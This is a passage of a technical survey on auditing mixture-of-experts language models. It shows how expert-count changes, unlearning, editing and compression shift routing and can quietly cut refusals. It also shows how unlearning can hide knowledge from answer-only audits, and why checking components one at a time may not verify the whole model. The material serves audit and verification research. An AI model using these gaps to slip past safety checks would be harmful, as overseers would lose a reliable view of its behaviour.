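Accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by less than two points in these models, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer. With half of the experts, OLMoE's increase reached 36 points.

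This change alters no expert's weights. In the first affected layer, the experts that still run are a subset of those that ran before, and they receive the same input. Every per-expert finding about what they compute remains true, yet the model refuses less often. None of the three affected models rescales the routing weights to sum to one, so dropping an expert also shrinks the routed experts' combined output. This can't fully explain the drop in refusals, because two of the other six models don't rescale either.

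Most of the damage arose while the model was processing the prompt and generating its first few tokens. When Potraghloo and colleagues reduced the number of experts only after the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, the change in the three models was between −2.1 and +1.3 points. Other researchers have found that refusal in mixture-of-experts models can depend on a few experts and routers.

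### Unlearning can move a topic to other experts

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. A simple method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted topic. Zhuang and colleagues applied it to two mixture-of-experts models and tracked which experts ran on that text. The overlap with the experts originally selected fell steadily as unlearning went on.

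This happened even when they froze the routers, because an updated expert in one layer changes the state that the next router scores. Zhuang and colleagues call the result a shortcut. The training reduces its loss by sending inputs about the topic to experts that know little about it, and then damages those experts. The experts that held the knowledge may keep much of it. An auditor who tests only the model's answers could conclude that the knowledge is gone, although a later routing change might make it available again.

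The damage to other abilities was severe. Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 42% to 30% (guessing would give 25%), but its MMLU score also fell from 60% to 34%. Zhuang and colleagues then updated only the expert most involved with the topic, along with its router, and added a penalty that kept the router selecting that expert. Accuracy on the hazardous questions again fell to 30%, but the MMLU score fell only to 50%. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at about the same level of forgetting, the MMLU score was 51% after updating one expert, 47% after updating six experts in one layer, and 26% after updating six in different layers.

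Xie and colleagues argue that a single expert is too few, because models spread a topic over several. They also explain why the usual protection for other abilities fails. Unlearning normally includes some ordinary text, called retain data, on which the model must keep performing well. But an expert learns only from tokens that the router sends to it, so the update to one expert is

−p_f × (average forgetting gradient) + λ × p_r × (average retaining gradient)

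Here p_f and p_r are the shares of forget tokens and retain tokens that reach the expert, and λ sets the overall importance of retaining. If an expert receives 40% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens, and λ is 1, forgetting has 20 times the weight of retaining. Raising λ to 20 would balance this expert but would weaken forgetting in others that already receive plenty of retain data.

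Xie and colleagues instead update only the experts that receive unusually many forget tokens, and give extra weight to the retain tokens that reach those experts. At a similar level of forgetting, this preserved 9% more general ability than the best earlier method. The model still needs another audit, because the updated experts can change later routes.

### Editing facts in one layer changes routes in later ones

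Knowledge editing changes single facts, such as who runs a company, by adjusting a few weights. In *MoEEdit*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 such edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, all in layer 7 or below. They compared the experts selected in layers 11 to 40 before and after editing, using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The results below are for prompts about unedited facts. The third column converts the similarity into a rough number of experts. The last column shows how well each method preserved the model's answers to prompts that the edits weren't meant to affect, a score that was 84.5 before editing.

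| Editing method | Similarity, layers 11–20 | Original experts still selected, out of 8 | Score on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 16% | 2.3 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 25% | 3.2 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small updates | 49% | 5.2 | 71.5 |
| UnKE | 50% | 5.3 | 48.2 |
| MoEEdit | 87% | 7.4 | 81.0 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, changes in layer 7 replaced about five of the eight experts selected in each of layers 11 to 20, even though the experts and routers in those later layers had not changed. An auditor who re-examined only the edited layer would have missed that most of the layers above it were now running different experts.

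MoEEdit protects the routes by restricting how an edit can change an expert. An expert's last matrix W multiplies an internal list of numbers k to produce the expert's output, so adding Δ to W changes the output by Δk. Gu and colleagues collect k on a set of prompts they want to preserve, find the directions in which these lists have almost no component, and allow Δ to act only along those directions. Δk is then close to zero on the preserved prompts, so later routers receive nearly the same state as before the edit. Without this restriction, the similarity in layers 11 to 20 fell from 87% to 74%.

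The protection applies only to the preserved prompts and others that produce similar internal lists. An auditor could ask the developer to include the audit's prompts in the preserved set, which would help keep the earlier results relevant after an edit.

Maksimov and colleagues' successor method keeps the restriction but calculates the update once, at the last edited layer, and spreads it over the earlier ones. It edited 1,000 facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B in 77 seconds, compared with 477 for the earlier method, with slightly lower scores in most tests. Their main comparisons cover edit quality and speed but not route similarity, so they don't show whether the faster method keeps routing as steady.

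### Compressed models

Developers compress mixture-of-experts models by deleting experts, merging several into one, or storing weights with fewer digits (quantisation). Deleting an expert sends its inputs to other experts, and merging creates experts that no auditor has seen.

*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, 2026), a poster presented at an event during ICML 2026, compares compression methods including merging, quantisation and pruning. It covers versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, with varying proportions of safety data. Merging made fairness and safety results the least stable. Quantisation was generally steadier but still had some effect. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on certain fairness tests, but their written answers differed more from the original model's.

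*It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports a similar example. Random deletion at the heavier of two compression levels raised the model's score on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, from 52.9 to 56.8, while its score on predicting the last word of a passage fell from 60.6 to 47.0. It would be hard to argue that the model had become more ethical, but an auditor who looked only at the first score might approve it.

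How much a model loses when experts are removed depends on the task. In *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), Qwen3-30B kept 99.1% of its score on classification-type tasks with half its experts removed, but dropped 22 points on writing descriptions of websites' domains and 25 on writing email templates. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports almost no loss in code generation after deleting half the experts from two much larger models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2. A good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about safety behaviour, which neither of these comparisons measured.

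Some of the damage comes from a mismatch between the old router and the new set of experts. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) found that retraining only the routers recovered much of the lost performance, especially in models with many small experts. But this retraining changes the routes again, so a developer should finish it before the auditor starts.

### What to re-examine after a change

Comparing a model's answers before and after an update can't confirm that its routes are the same. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. If two experts produce the same output for one input and have the same routing weight, swapping them leaves every token's probability unchanged. They may still differ on other inputs, so the auditor has to compare the routes themselves.

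Jin and colleagues measure such differences with a drift score, which they use to discard unsuitable responses during reinforcement learning. For each layer, they calculate each expert's share of the selections in each of two runs. They add up the absolute differences between the two runs' shares, halve the total, and average over the layers. A score of 0 means that every expert had the same share in both runs, and 1 means that the runs had no experts in common.

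This score takes little compute, but it can miss changes in routing. If one token moves from expert A to expert B while another moves from B to A, the shares stay the same and the score is 0. Jaccard similarity for each token, which Gu and colleagues used, would detect both moves. Both measures describe only the prompts tested.

The table shows what an auditor could keep after each kind of change, assuming that the original findings were correct.

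| Change | What still holds | What needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| Different software or batch size | What each expert computes, apart from rounding | Routes and answers, in the software that users will have |
| Fewer experts per token | What each expert computes | Combined outputs, inputs to later layers, and refusals |
| Editing or unlearning in some experts | What the unchanged experts compute | The changed experts, and the inputs to all later layers |
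| Deleted experts or retrained routers | What the remaining experts compute | The inputs to the remaining experts in that layer and all later ones |
| Merged experts | What the unmerged experts compute | The merged experts, and the inputs to all later layers |

An auditor can prepare for small routing changes by testing experts that narrowly missed selection. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the 12 highest-scoring experts on each token instead of eight would take 50% more expert computation and show what the most likely substitutes do with that input. This would cover many of the swaps that rounding causes, but it would help little with a model edited with AdaLoRA, where some layers kept only about two of the original eight experts.

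## Do interactions rule out module-by-module verification in principle?

Experts that all pass their audits can still produce an unacceptable result together, as in the example of the poison and the dose. Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that checking parts separately can never show that the whole system is safe. A related view is common in safety engineering. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, point out that a mobile robot could kill someone without any component failing, because it cannot stop early for moving obstacles. Mathematicians and computer scientists have made the argument more precise, so we can see exactly what it proves.

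### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents can be unable to do something forbidden separately but able to do it together. The theorem is about agents and the software tools they use, not the inside of a neural network. It relies on four definitions:

- A capability is something a system can do, such as searching for flights or querying a database.
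- A rule (Spera's term is hyperedge) lists one or more capabilities that together make another one available. It applies only when the system has all of them.
- The closure of a set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears.
- A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and only f is forbidden. Its single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent that has only u₁ can't use the rule, so its closure is {u₁} and it is safe. An agent that has only u₂ is safe for the same reason. If the two agents cooperate, they have both capabilities and can reach f.

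The example works only because the rule has two requirements. If every rule had just one, anything the agents could reach together could be reached from a single capability through a chain of rules. The agent with that capability could follow the whole chain alone, so it would already have been unsafe.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that the effect was already familiar in logic and computer security. Yet Spera concludes that a system whose designers validate its components separately has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully they design those components. This conclusion is broader than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but an auditor may be able to establish more about each part than that it is safe alone.

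Another of Spera's results, that every subset of a safe set is also safe, provides a way to do this. An auditor could choose one safe set M and require each agent's capabilities to lie inside it. The combined capabilities of any number of these agents would then also lie inside M, so the group would be safe. In the counterexample, M could be {u₁}, which amounts to banning u₂. The auditor would still check the agents one at a time, but against a stricter standard that takes the rule into account. However, agents would lose any harmless uses of u₂.

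Checking the whole group is also easy in this setting. Spera's algorithm computes a closure in time proportional to the size of the rule set, so an auditor who knows the rules can pool the agents' capabilities and check whether the closure contains anything forbidden. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera proves that the problem is equivalent to evaluating a simple form of Datalog, a database query language.

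Spera also argues from computational complexity that separate audits are insufficient. Detecting whether joint rules give a system new capabilities is P-complete, which means a computer can do it quickly but probably can't speed it up much by dividing the work among many processors. But a check that has to run in sequence can still proceed part by part. The closure algorithm itself handles one capability at a time and keeps a shared list of everything reached so far.

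An auditor might want to list every minimal dangerous combination in advance, but there may be too many to list. If f requires 30 ingredients and each has two possible sources, there are more than a billion. Checking whether one given combination is minimal is tractable, because the auditor only has to compute the closure of the combination and then the closure with each member left out. Spera claims that this check is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general, but that can't be right unless P = NP.

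Joint requirements, where one capability needs several others at once, are common in practice. Spera found them in 383 (43%) of 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks. This doesn't show how often they lead to anything dangerous.

Experts are harder to audit than the agents in Spera's framework, where removing a capability can never make a safe system unsafe. An expert can suppress what other experts produce, so removing it can make the model less safe. Qwen1.5-MoE answered more harmful requests when Potraghloo and colleagues ran fewer of its experts. So even if an auditor could write a list of permitted capabilities, it would not be enough for experts.

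### Stable parts that become unstable in alternation

Interactions can also cause trouble when every part, used alone, makes a quantity smaller. Control theorists study this in switched systems, where one of several rules updates the state at each step. Suppose that the state is a pair of numbers (x, y) and that there are two rules:

A₁: (x, y) → (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y)

A₂: (x, y) → (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y)

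As matrices, these are A₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. A matrix's eigenvalues determine how states grow or shrink when the same matrix acts on them repeatedly. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so either one alone eventually shrinks every state towards zero. The table shows the length of a state that starts at (1, 0).

| Steps | A₁ only | A₂ only | A₂ and A₁ in turn |
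|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.02 | 4.37 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 1,768 |

When A₂ acts alone, it adds 2x to y but also halves x, so the amount it adds soon shrinks to almost nothing. When the two alternate, the large y makes x large again at each A₁ step. A step of A₂ followed by a step of A₁ multiplies the state by the matrix [[4.25, 1], [1, 0.25]]. Its larger eigenvalue is about 4.49, so some states grow about 4.49-fold every two steps.

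Liberzon notes in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (2023) that such examples are easy to construct. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives a more extreme one, with two matrices whose eigenvalues are all zero. Either matrix alone would reduce every state to exactly zero after a few steps, but switching between them can still be unstable.

Two auditors could each have proved that their own matrix is stable. For A₁, the quantity |x| + 8|y| falls by at least a quarter at every step, and for A₂, 8|x| + |y| does. Both proofs are correct, but they use different measures. Applying A₂ once at (1, 0) raises the first auditor's measure from 1 to 16.5.

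The remedy is to find one measure of the state's size that decreases at every step, whichever matrix acts. Control theorists call this measure a common Lyapunov function. Liberzon explains that having one is sufficient for stability under arbitrary switching, and also necessary if stability means that a single bound on how slowly states shrink holds for every sequence of switches. *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems* (2025) restates a theorem that, for linear systems that change in steps, the measure can always be a norm, a generalised notion of length.

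With smaller numbers in the example, ordinary length is good enough. If c replaces the 2 in both matrices, the most that either can stretch a vector is

(√(1 + c²) + c) / 2

This factor is less than 1 whenever c is between 0 and 0.75. If c is 0.5, the factor is about 0.81, so any sequence of 48 steps shrinks every state more than 26,000-fold. The auditors can still check each matrix separately if they all use the same measure. If c is above 0.75, alternating the matrices makes some states grow, so no common measure exists.

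Finding a common measure can be very hard even when one exists. Liberzon says there is no systematic procedure for constructing one in general. *Polynomial Norms* says nobody knew, when it was published, whether any algorithm could always decide if a switched linear system is stable.

If the matrices commute, the order in which they act makes no difference, so any sequence is equivalent to one with all the A₁ steps first and all the A₂ steps after. In a long sequence, at least one of the matrices acts many times, so the state shrinks. The matrices in the example don't commute, and there is no reason to expect experts to.

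A common measure can also be stricter than necessary, because it covers every possible sequence. *Converse Lyapunov theorems for discrete-time linear switching systems with regular switching sequences* (2014) studies systems that allow only some sequences. The growth rate of such a system never exceeds that of the same matrices under arbitrary switching, and the system may be stable when arbitrary switching is not. For example, A₁ and A₂ are stable together if the system can switch only once. A router also restricts which experts can follow each other, so an auditor who knew those restrictions might be able to prove more.

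### How a network differs from a switched system

The comparison with a mixture-of-experts model is limited because stability concerns what happens if the steps continue forever, whereas a token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through only 48 layers. This fixed depth limits the growth but may not make it acceptable, since 48 alternating steps in the example would multiply the state's length by about 4 × 10¹⁵. It also makes eventual shrinkage less useful, since with A₂ alone the state takes four steps to return to its original length.

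A layer also makes a residual addition: it adds its output to the state it received, instead of replacing the state as a switched system does at each step. If the state is h and an expert outputs 0.5h, the layer produces 1.5h. So even if every expert shrinks its input, an auditor can't infer that the layer shrinks the state, and normally has no reason to expect the state to shrink at all.

Normalisation makes explosive growth in the state less of a concern, because it limits each expert's output however large the state becomes. If every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has a reading of at most 0.9 along some direction, the experts in all 48 layers can add at most 43.2 at any one position. Normalisation limits what attention adds in the same way. These limits grow in proportion to the number of layers, not exponentially.

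A small difference between two states can still compound, because each layer may enlarge the difference it receives. An auditor trying to show that two similar prompts lead to similar answers could therefore still face the problem in the matrix example, where every layer passes by its own measure but not by a shared one.

### Properties that compare several runs

Whether findings about parts combine also depends on the kind of property being checked. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish properties of individual runs from properties of a system's whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. A run is a complete record of what a system does on one occasion. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a property of individual runs, because one run is enough to prove a violation. "Secret inputs never affect what the public sees", known as noninterference,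 is a hyperproperty. To test it, an auditor must compare one run with another in which the secret inputs are different or absent.

Properties of individual runs are relatively easy to combine, because every run of a combined system contains a run of each part. If one part never does X and another never does Y, both facts remain true after the parts are connected, provided that each part receives only inputs that its audit covered. The auditor still has to show that these facts imply the property wanted for the whole.

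Properties about information carry over less reliably from individual experts to the whole model. Suppose that a secret s is either +1 or −1, and an unrelated feature a of the text is +1 or −1 equally often. Expert A outputs a, expert B outputs s × a, and the layer averages them.

| Secret s | Feature a | Expert A | Expert B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
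| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Whatever the secret is, each expert outputs +1 half the time and −1 the other half. An auditor who studied either expert's outputs alone would correctly conclude that they contain no information about the secret. But the average is zero exactly when the secret is −1, so the layer's output reveals the secret completely.

A stricter test would detect the problem. The auditor changes the secret, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the output changes, rather than looking for a statistical relationship. Expert B fails because its output flips. If every part of a system passes this test, the whole system does too. Two runs that differ only in the secret produce identical outputs at the first step, so the parts at the next step receive identical inputs, and so on to the end.

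In a transformer, these parts would have to include much more than the experts. If the secret is a word in the prompt, the embedding table fails the test, because a different word gives a different vector. The residual stream then carries that difference past every expert. The secret could reach the output layer even if none of the 6,144 experts' outputs depended on it, so an audit of the experts alone can't establish that no information about it gets through.

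### A loop that leaks a secret

In security research, McLean (1994) worked out which such properties hold for a combined system when both parts have them, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. The table compares a chain, in which the first part sends its output to the second, with a loop, in which the second also sends output back.

| Property of both parts | Holds for a chain | Holds for a loop |
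|---|---|---|
| Separability: any possible secret activity can occur with any possible public activity | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference: removing all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference: any possible secret inputs can occur with any possible public activity | Yes | Not always |

McLean explains the failure in the last row with an earlier counterexample by McCullough. In a slightly simplified version, two machines process secret jobs. When a public user sends a cancel command, an idle machine outputs "nothing to cancel" half of the time, at random, and otherwise outputs nothing. A busy machine never outputs this message. Suppose each machine, when working alone, always finishes its secret jobs before a cancel command arrives. Whether it outputs the message is then random and reveals nothing about the jobs.

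Now suppose each machine sends its finished jobs to the other. A secret job circulates between them indefinitely, so one machine is always busy.

| Announcements after a cancel command | No secret job | A secret job |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine | 25% | 50% |
| First machine only | 25% | 25% |
| Second machine only | 25% | 25% |
| Both machines | 25% | 0% |

A user who sees both announcements knows there is no secret job. Someone controlling the secret jobs could use this to send the user about 0.16 bits per command (McLean gives 0.17), even though neither machine leaks anything by itself.

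McLean traces the problem to the fact that generalized noninterference requires certain runs to be possible, such as one with both a secret job and two announcements. A loop rules out many runs, because each machine's output has to match the other's input. Clarkson and Schneider give a simpler example of the same effect. If a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always reveals the secret. By contrast, removing possible runs can never violate a requirement that each run must meet on its own.

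The problem also affects a version of noninterference that several practical security tools enforce. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each satisfy it and still be insecure when they run in parallel.

Within one pass through a language model, the layers form a chain, which is the more favourable arrangement. Generating text adds a loop because each new token becomes part of the next input. McLean's results for chains still don't apply directly to layers, because they require separate secret and public channels, and every expert receives the whole state. To use them, an auditor would have to divide the state into secret and public directions and show that every layer preserves the same division.

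### "Does not follow" and "cannot be done"

A counterexample shows that a conclusion doesn't follow from particular premises. None of these results proves that part-by-part verification is impossible, which would require showing that no set of facts about the parts and their connections is ever enough to verify the whole model.

*Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023), which presents a system for proving properties of programs, gives an example of the difference. One program satisfies generalized noninterference and passes its results to another that satisfies ordinary noninterference, and the goal is to prove that the combination satisfies the generalized version. The logic's basic rules can't combine the natural descriptions of the two programs, because the first guarantees less than the second assumes. But those rules can prove any true statement of the kind the logic covers, so more precise descriptions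 of the same programs exist that do fit together. An auditor could therefore, in principle, complete the proof by establishing more about the programs, without changing them.

Feedback doesn't always rule out module-by-module verification either. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove that noninterference holds for combined systems without feedback, and they give a way to connect parts that preserves it when there is feedback.

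Clarkson and Schneider show that if any violation of a requirement comparing runs is visible in at most k runs, an auditor can treat k copies of the system as one larger system and check each of its runs separately. To prove that a secret never changes a model's answer, the auditor would need two copies. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each pair of states would contain 4,096 numbers, and the auditor would look for conditions on the pair that hold from layer to layer. Some requirements have no fixed k, such as the requirement that a system never reveal all the pieces of a divided secret, however many pieces there are.

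For a model with fixed software and a maximum prompt length, module-by-module verification is always possible in principle. The number of possible prompts is finite, so an auditor could list what every component does with every input it can receive. Together with the connections between components, these lists would determine the model's behaviour exactly, including every interaction. But compiling them would take at least as much work as testing the whole model on every prompt, which is infeasible even for prompts of ten tokens.

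The practical obstacle is therefore finding conditions that are simple enough to check but strong enough to imply the desired property of the whole model. This can be very hard in the worst case but still possible in useful cases. Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, studied how to connect secure computer systems without creating new ways around their access rules. They found that most of the problems involved are NP-complete, even for very simple rules, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But they also proved that engineers can build a secure network step by step from smaller secure connections.

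## What assumptions would a whole-model guarantee need?

An auditor can find suitable conditions by limiting the model's state one layer at a time. The auditor chooses a set of allowed states for each point in the model and proves that each layer turns every state in one set into a state in the next. If every state in the last set leads to acceptable text, the guarantee follows.

### A proof by induction over the layers

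In Qwen3-30B-A3B, let S₀ be the set of states allowed before the first layer, and let S₁ to S₄₈ be the sets allowed after each layer. Let T₁ to T₄₈ be the sets allowed partway through each layer, after attention but before the experts. For a set of prompts D and a property Q of the model's output, the auditor has to prove four conditions:

1. For every prompt in D, the embedding table gives every position a state in S₀.
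2. In each layer n, if the states at all positions are in Sₙ₋₁, they are all in Tₙ once attention has added its output.
3. In each layer n, for every state h in Tₙ and every route that the router can select at h, the new state h + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) is in Sₙ. Here x is the rescaled h, and the sum runs over the experts in the route.
4. Whenever the final states are all in S₄₈, the output has property Q.

If all four conditions hold, the output has property Q for every prompt in D. The proof is by induction over the layers. All the states start in S₀ by condition 1. If they are in Sₙ₋₁ before layer n, condition 2 puts them in Tₙ and condition 3 then puts them in Sₙ. They are therefore in S₄₈ after all 48 layers, and Q follows from condition 4.

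Suppose the auditor monitors one direction in the state. The embedding table never gives a reading above 0.5, attention adds at most 0.1 per layer, and no expert's output reads more than 0.9. The routing weights sum to one, so the experts together also add at most 0.9 per layer. The auditor can let Sₙ contain every vector with a reading of at most 0.5 + n, which limits the reading after 48 layers to 48.5. If the model can produce a forbidden word only when the reading exceeds 50, it never produces that word. If a reading above 10 is enough to produce the word, the proof fails unless the auditor can lower the limit for every expert to about 0.098.

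The model adds each new token to its input, so the guarantee covers a complete answer only if D also contains every longer text the model could create from the original prompts. The simplest choice for D is the set of all token sequences up to the maximum length.

These sets treat each position separately, so they leave out facts about which states occur together, such as that two signals never appear in the same text. An auditor who needs such facts can instead use sets of lists, where each list gives one state for every position. The proof stays the same, but these sets are much harder to describe.

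Computer scientists have long used this kind of argument to verify software. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, describe its usual form, the inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the desired property. They find a simpler invariant for each component of a system and combine these into one for the whole. They used this method, partly by hand, to find an invariant for an industrial protocol at the database company MongoDB, which existing automatic tools could not do. But their components share no variables, whereas all experts write to the same state.

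Verifiers for neural networks also work layer by layer. They start with a set that contains every permitted input, calculate a set that contains everything each layer could produce, and check the last set against the requirement (*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, 2025). A well-chosen condition at a middle layer can save time. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), researchers split one proof about an aircraft collision-avoidance network at the fifth layer and finished it in 7 minutes instead of 31. For two harder properties, they could not find a single condition that worked and had to divide the proof into cases.

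### What the expert audits contribute

Audits of single experts supply only part of condition 3.

| Condition | What per-expert audits supply | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Nothing | A check of the embedding table |
| 2. Attention | Nothing | Limits on 32 attention heads in each layer |
| 3. Experts | A limit on each expert's output for every input that can reach it | The possible routes and weights, and a proof that the sum stays in the next set |
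| 4. End | Nothing | A proof that links the final states to text |

Condition 1 is the easiest to check. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3 uses rotary position embeddings, which act inside attention. A token therefore has the same starting vector wherever it appears, so checking 151,669 vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, covers the starting vectors of every possible prompt.

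Condition 2 is manageable for simple limits. An attention head copies an average of vectors from the positions it can see, and that average can't have a higher reading than the highest reading among those vectors, however long the prompt is. More precise claims are harder to prove. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that attention multiplies varying quantities by each other and then applies a softmax, and that the simpler networks most verifiers handle do neither.

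Even the limit on one expert can be hard to calculate exactly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verification is NP-complete for some simple networks, and that a solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. The auditor will often have to accept a limit above the expert's true maximum, and these excesses add up over the layers.

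### Contracts between components

A fixed limit for every expert is crude, because an expert might add a lot in some states and nothing in others. An assume-guarantee contract can describe this variation. It pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its output that must hold whenever the assumption does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli.

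Suppose every expert in the example satisfies two contracts. It never adds more than 0.9 to the state's reading, and it lowers any reading above 9 by at least 0.1. If the reading after attention is at most 9, the experts can raise it to at most 9.9. If it is between 9 and 10, they lower it to at most 9.9. Attention in the next layer adds at most 0.1, so the reading is again at most 10. The reading therefore never exceeds 10, however many layers the model has, and the auditor no longer needs a limit of 0.098 for every expert.

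Ordinary training doesn't particularly encourage experts to satisfy the second contract. The contract would also be awkward to check, because an expert receives only the rescaled state. If one state has a reading of 5 and another is exactly twice as long, with a reading of 10, the expert receives practically the same input for both. The auditor would also need limits on the state's length.

Contracts also help with the example of the poison and the dose. Expert C adds 4 × max(0, a + b − 1.5), so an audit of C can prove that it stays within its limit of 1 as long as the signals a and b total at most 1.75. The auditor must then show that a + b never exceeds 1.75. If both signals can reach C, this step fails and the auditor doesn't get a guarantee. This method won't miss the interaction, but it may also fail when the dangerous combination never occurs, because the auditor can't prove that it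 never does.

Contracts can go wrong if they depend on each other in a circle. Suppose X guarantees an output of at most 1 if Y's output is at most 1, and Y guarantees the same if X's is. If both output 5, neither has broken its contract, because both assumptions are false. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove that contracts of this kind are enough for a network of controllers if each component's guarantee implies the assumptions other components make about that component, and there is no circle of assumptions that components could violate. Within one pass through a language model, later layers can't affect earlier ones, so the auditor can avoid circles by following the order of the layers.

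Kanno and colleagues also point out that dividing a system into smaller parts makes the proof more conservative, because the analysis of each part has to treat the behaviour of the others as uncertain. An audit of 6,144 separate experts divides the model very finely. An auditor could instead treat each layer's 128 experts and their router as one component, which would take account of which outputs actually occur together. There would then be only 48 components to check, but each would be much harder to analyse.

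### Six assumptions

A whole-model guarantee of this kind depends on six assumptions:

1. The proof covers every component. Suppose all the experts keep to their limit of 0.9, but the auditor hasn't checked attention, and one attention head adds 100. The final reading can then be far above 48.5 even though every finding about the experts is correct.

2. Each expert's limit holds for every input that can reach it. If the auditor tested only typical inputs, the induction stops at the first state outside the tested set. Covering too large a set is safe, but it can make a harmless component fail or hide differences between components. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. When the researchers allowed all small changes to the input, they couldn't tell the heads apart, but they could when they used sets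 fitted to groups of paraphrases.

3. Neighbouring layers use the same measure, or the auditor proves how to translate between their measures. Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, allow such translations in robots, where one layer of the controller works with motor forces and another with regions on a map. But translating can be costly. In the example of two matrices that are stable alone but not in alternation, a state of size 1 by one auditor's measure can have size 8 by the other's. Translating at every switch gives a valid limit on growth over 48 alternating steps, but that limit exceeds 10³⁶, while the state really grows about 4 × 10¹⁵-fold.

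4. The auditor either proves that some routes can't occur or allows for all of them. If the proof covers only the routes seen in tests, an unfamiliar prompt or a rounding error can send a token along a route that the proof doesn't cover.

5. The weights stay frozen, and the proof specifies the arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave when a computer adds numbers in a particular order or with a particular precision. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect this. These networks were deliberate attacks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks have the problem. But it does show that a correct proof about a model on paper may be false for the model that people use. The proof also has to fix the number of experts per token and any rescaling of their weights, since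 operators can change these without touching an expert.

6. The auditor can express the property as a condition on internal states. "The reading along this direction stays below 10" is such a condition, but "the model never helps anyone to make a nerve agent" isn't. If the only evidence that links the direction to dangerous text comes from samples, condition 4 remains unproved. The auditor then has a guarantee about a number inside the model and only evidence about what the model writes.

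Under the second assumption, auditors can work separately if they agree on all the sets in advance, even though the inputs that can reach an expert in layer 20 depend on the first 19 layers. One team proves that layer 19's outputs always stay in S₁₉, while another assumes that layer 20's inputs are in S₁₉. If the proof for a layer fails, the teams have to enlarge that layer's output set or choose a different property, and then repeat the later proofs.

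### Counting the routes

Allowing for every route seems to require a lot of computation. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router can choose eight of 128 experts in about 1.43 × 10¹² ways. Over 48 layers, a single token has about 10⁵⁸³ possible sequences of routes.

The router's weights alone are unlikely to rule out any of these sets. If the 128 router vectors are linearly independent, as they almost certainly are in a space of 2,048 dimensions, then for any eight experts some vector gives those eight the highest scores. Only facts about which states are reachable can exclude a route. For short prompts, most sequences of routes never occur, since there are fewer than 10⁵² prompts of ten tokens. Possible prompts outnumber route sequences only at 113 tokens or more. But the auditor can't tell from these counts which sequences never occur, and so can't use them to exclude any particular one.

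Additive limits avoid the problem because they still hold when expert outputs are averaged, so one limit for each of the 6,144 experts covers all 10⁵⁸³ sequences. But the auditor has to assume that the worst expert dominates every layer. Suppose that in each layer one expert can reach 0.9 and the other 127 never exceed 0.05. The experts' total over 48 layers could then be as high as 43.2. Even one fact about routing can make the guarantee much stronger. If the auditor can also prove that the worst expert's routing weight never exceeds 0.5, the limit per layer falls to 0.475 and the total to 22.8.

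Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, try to restrict the routes by proving that the router stays within a pool of experts. They wanted to certify that changing a few words of a text can't change how a model classifies it, for example as a positive or negative film review. The method has three steps:

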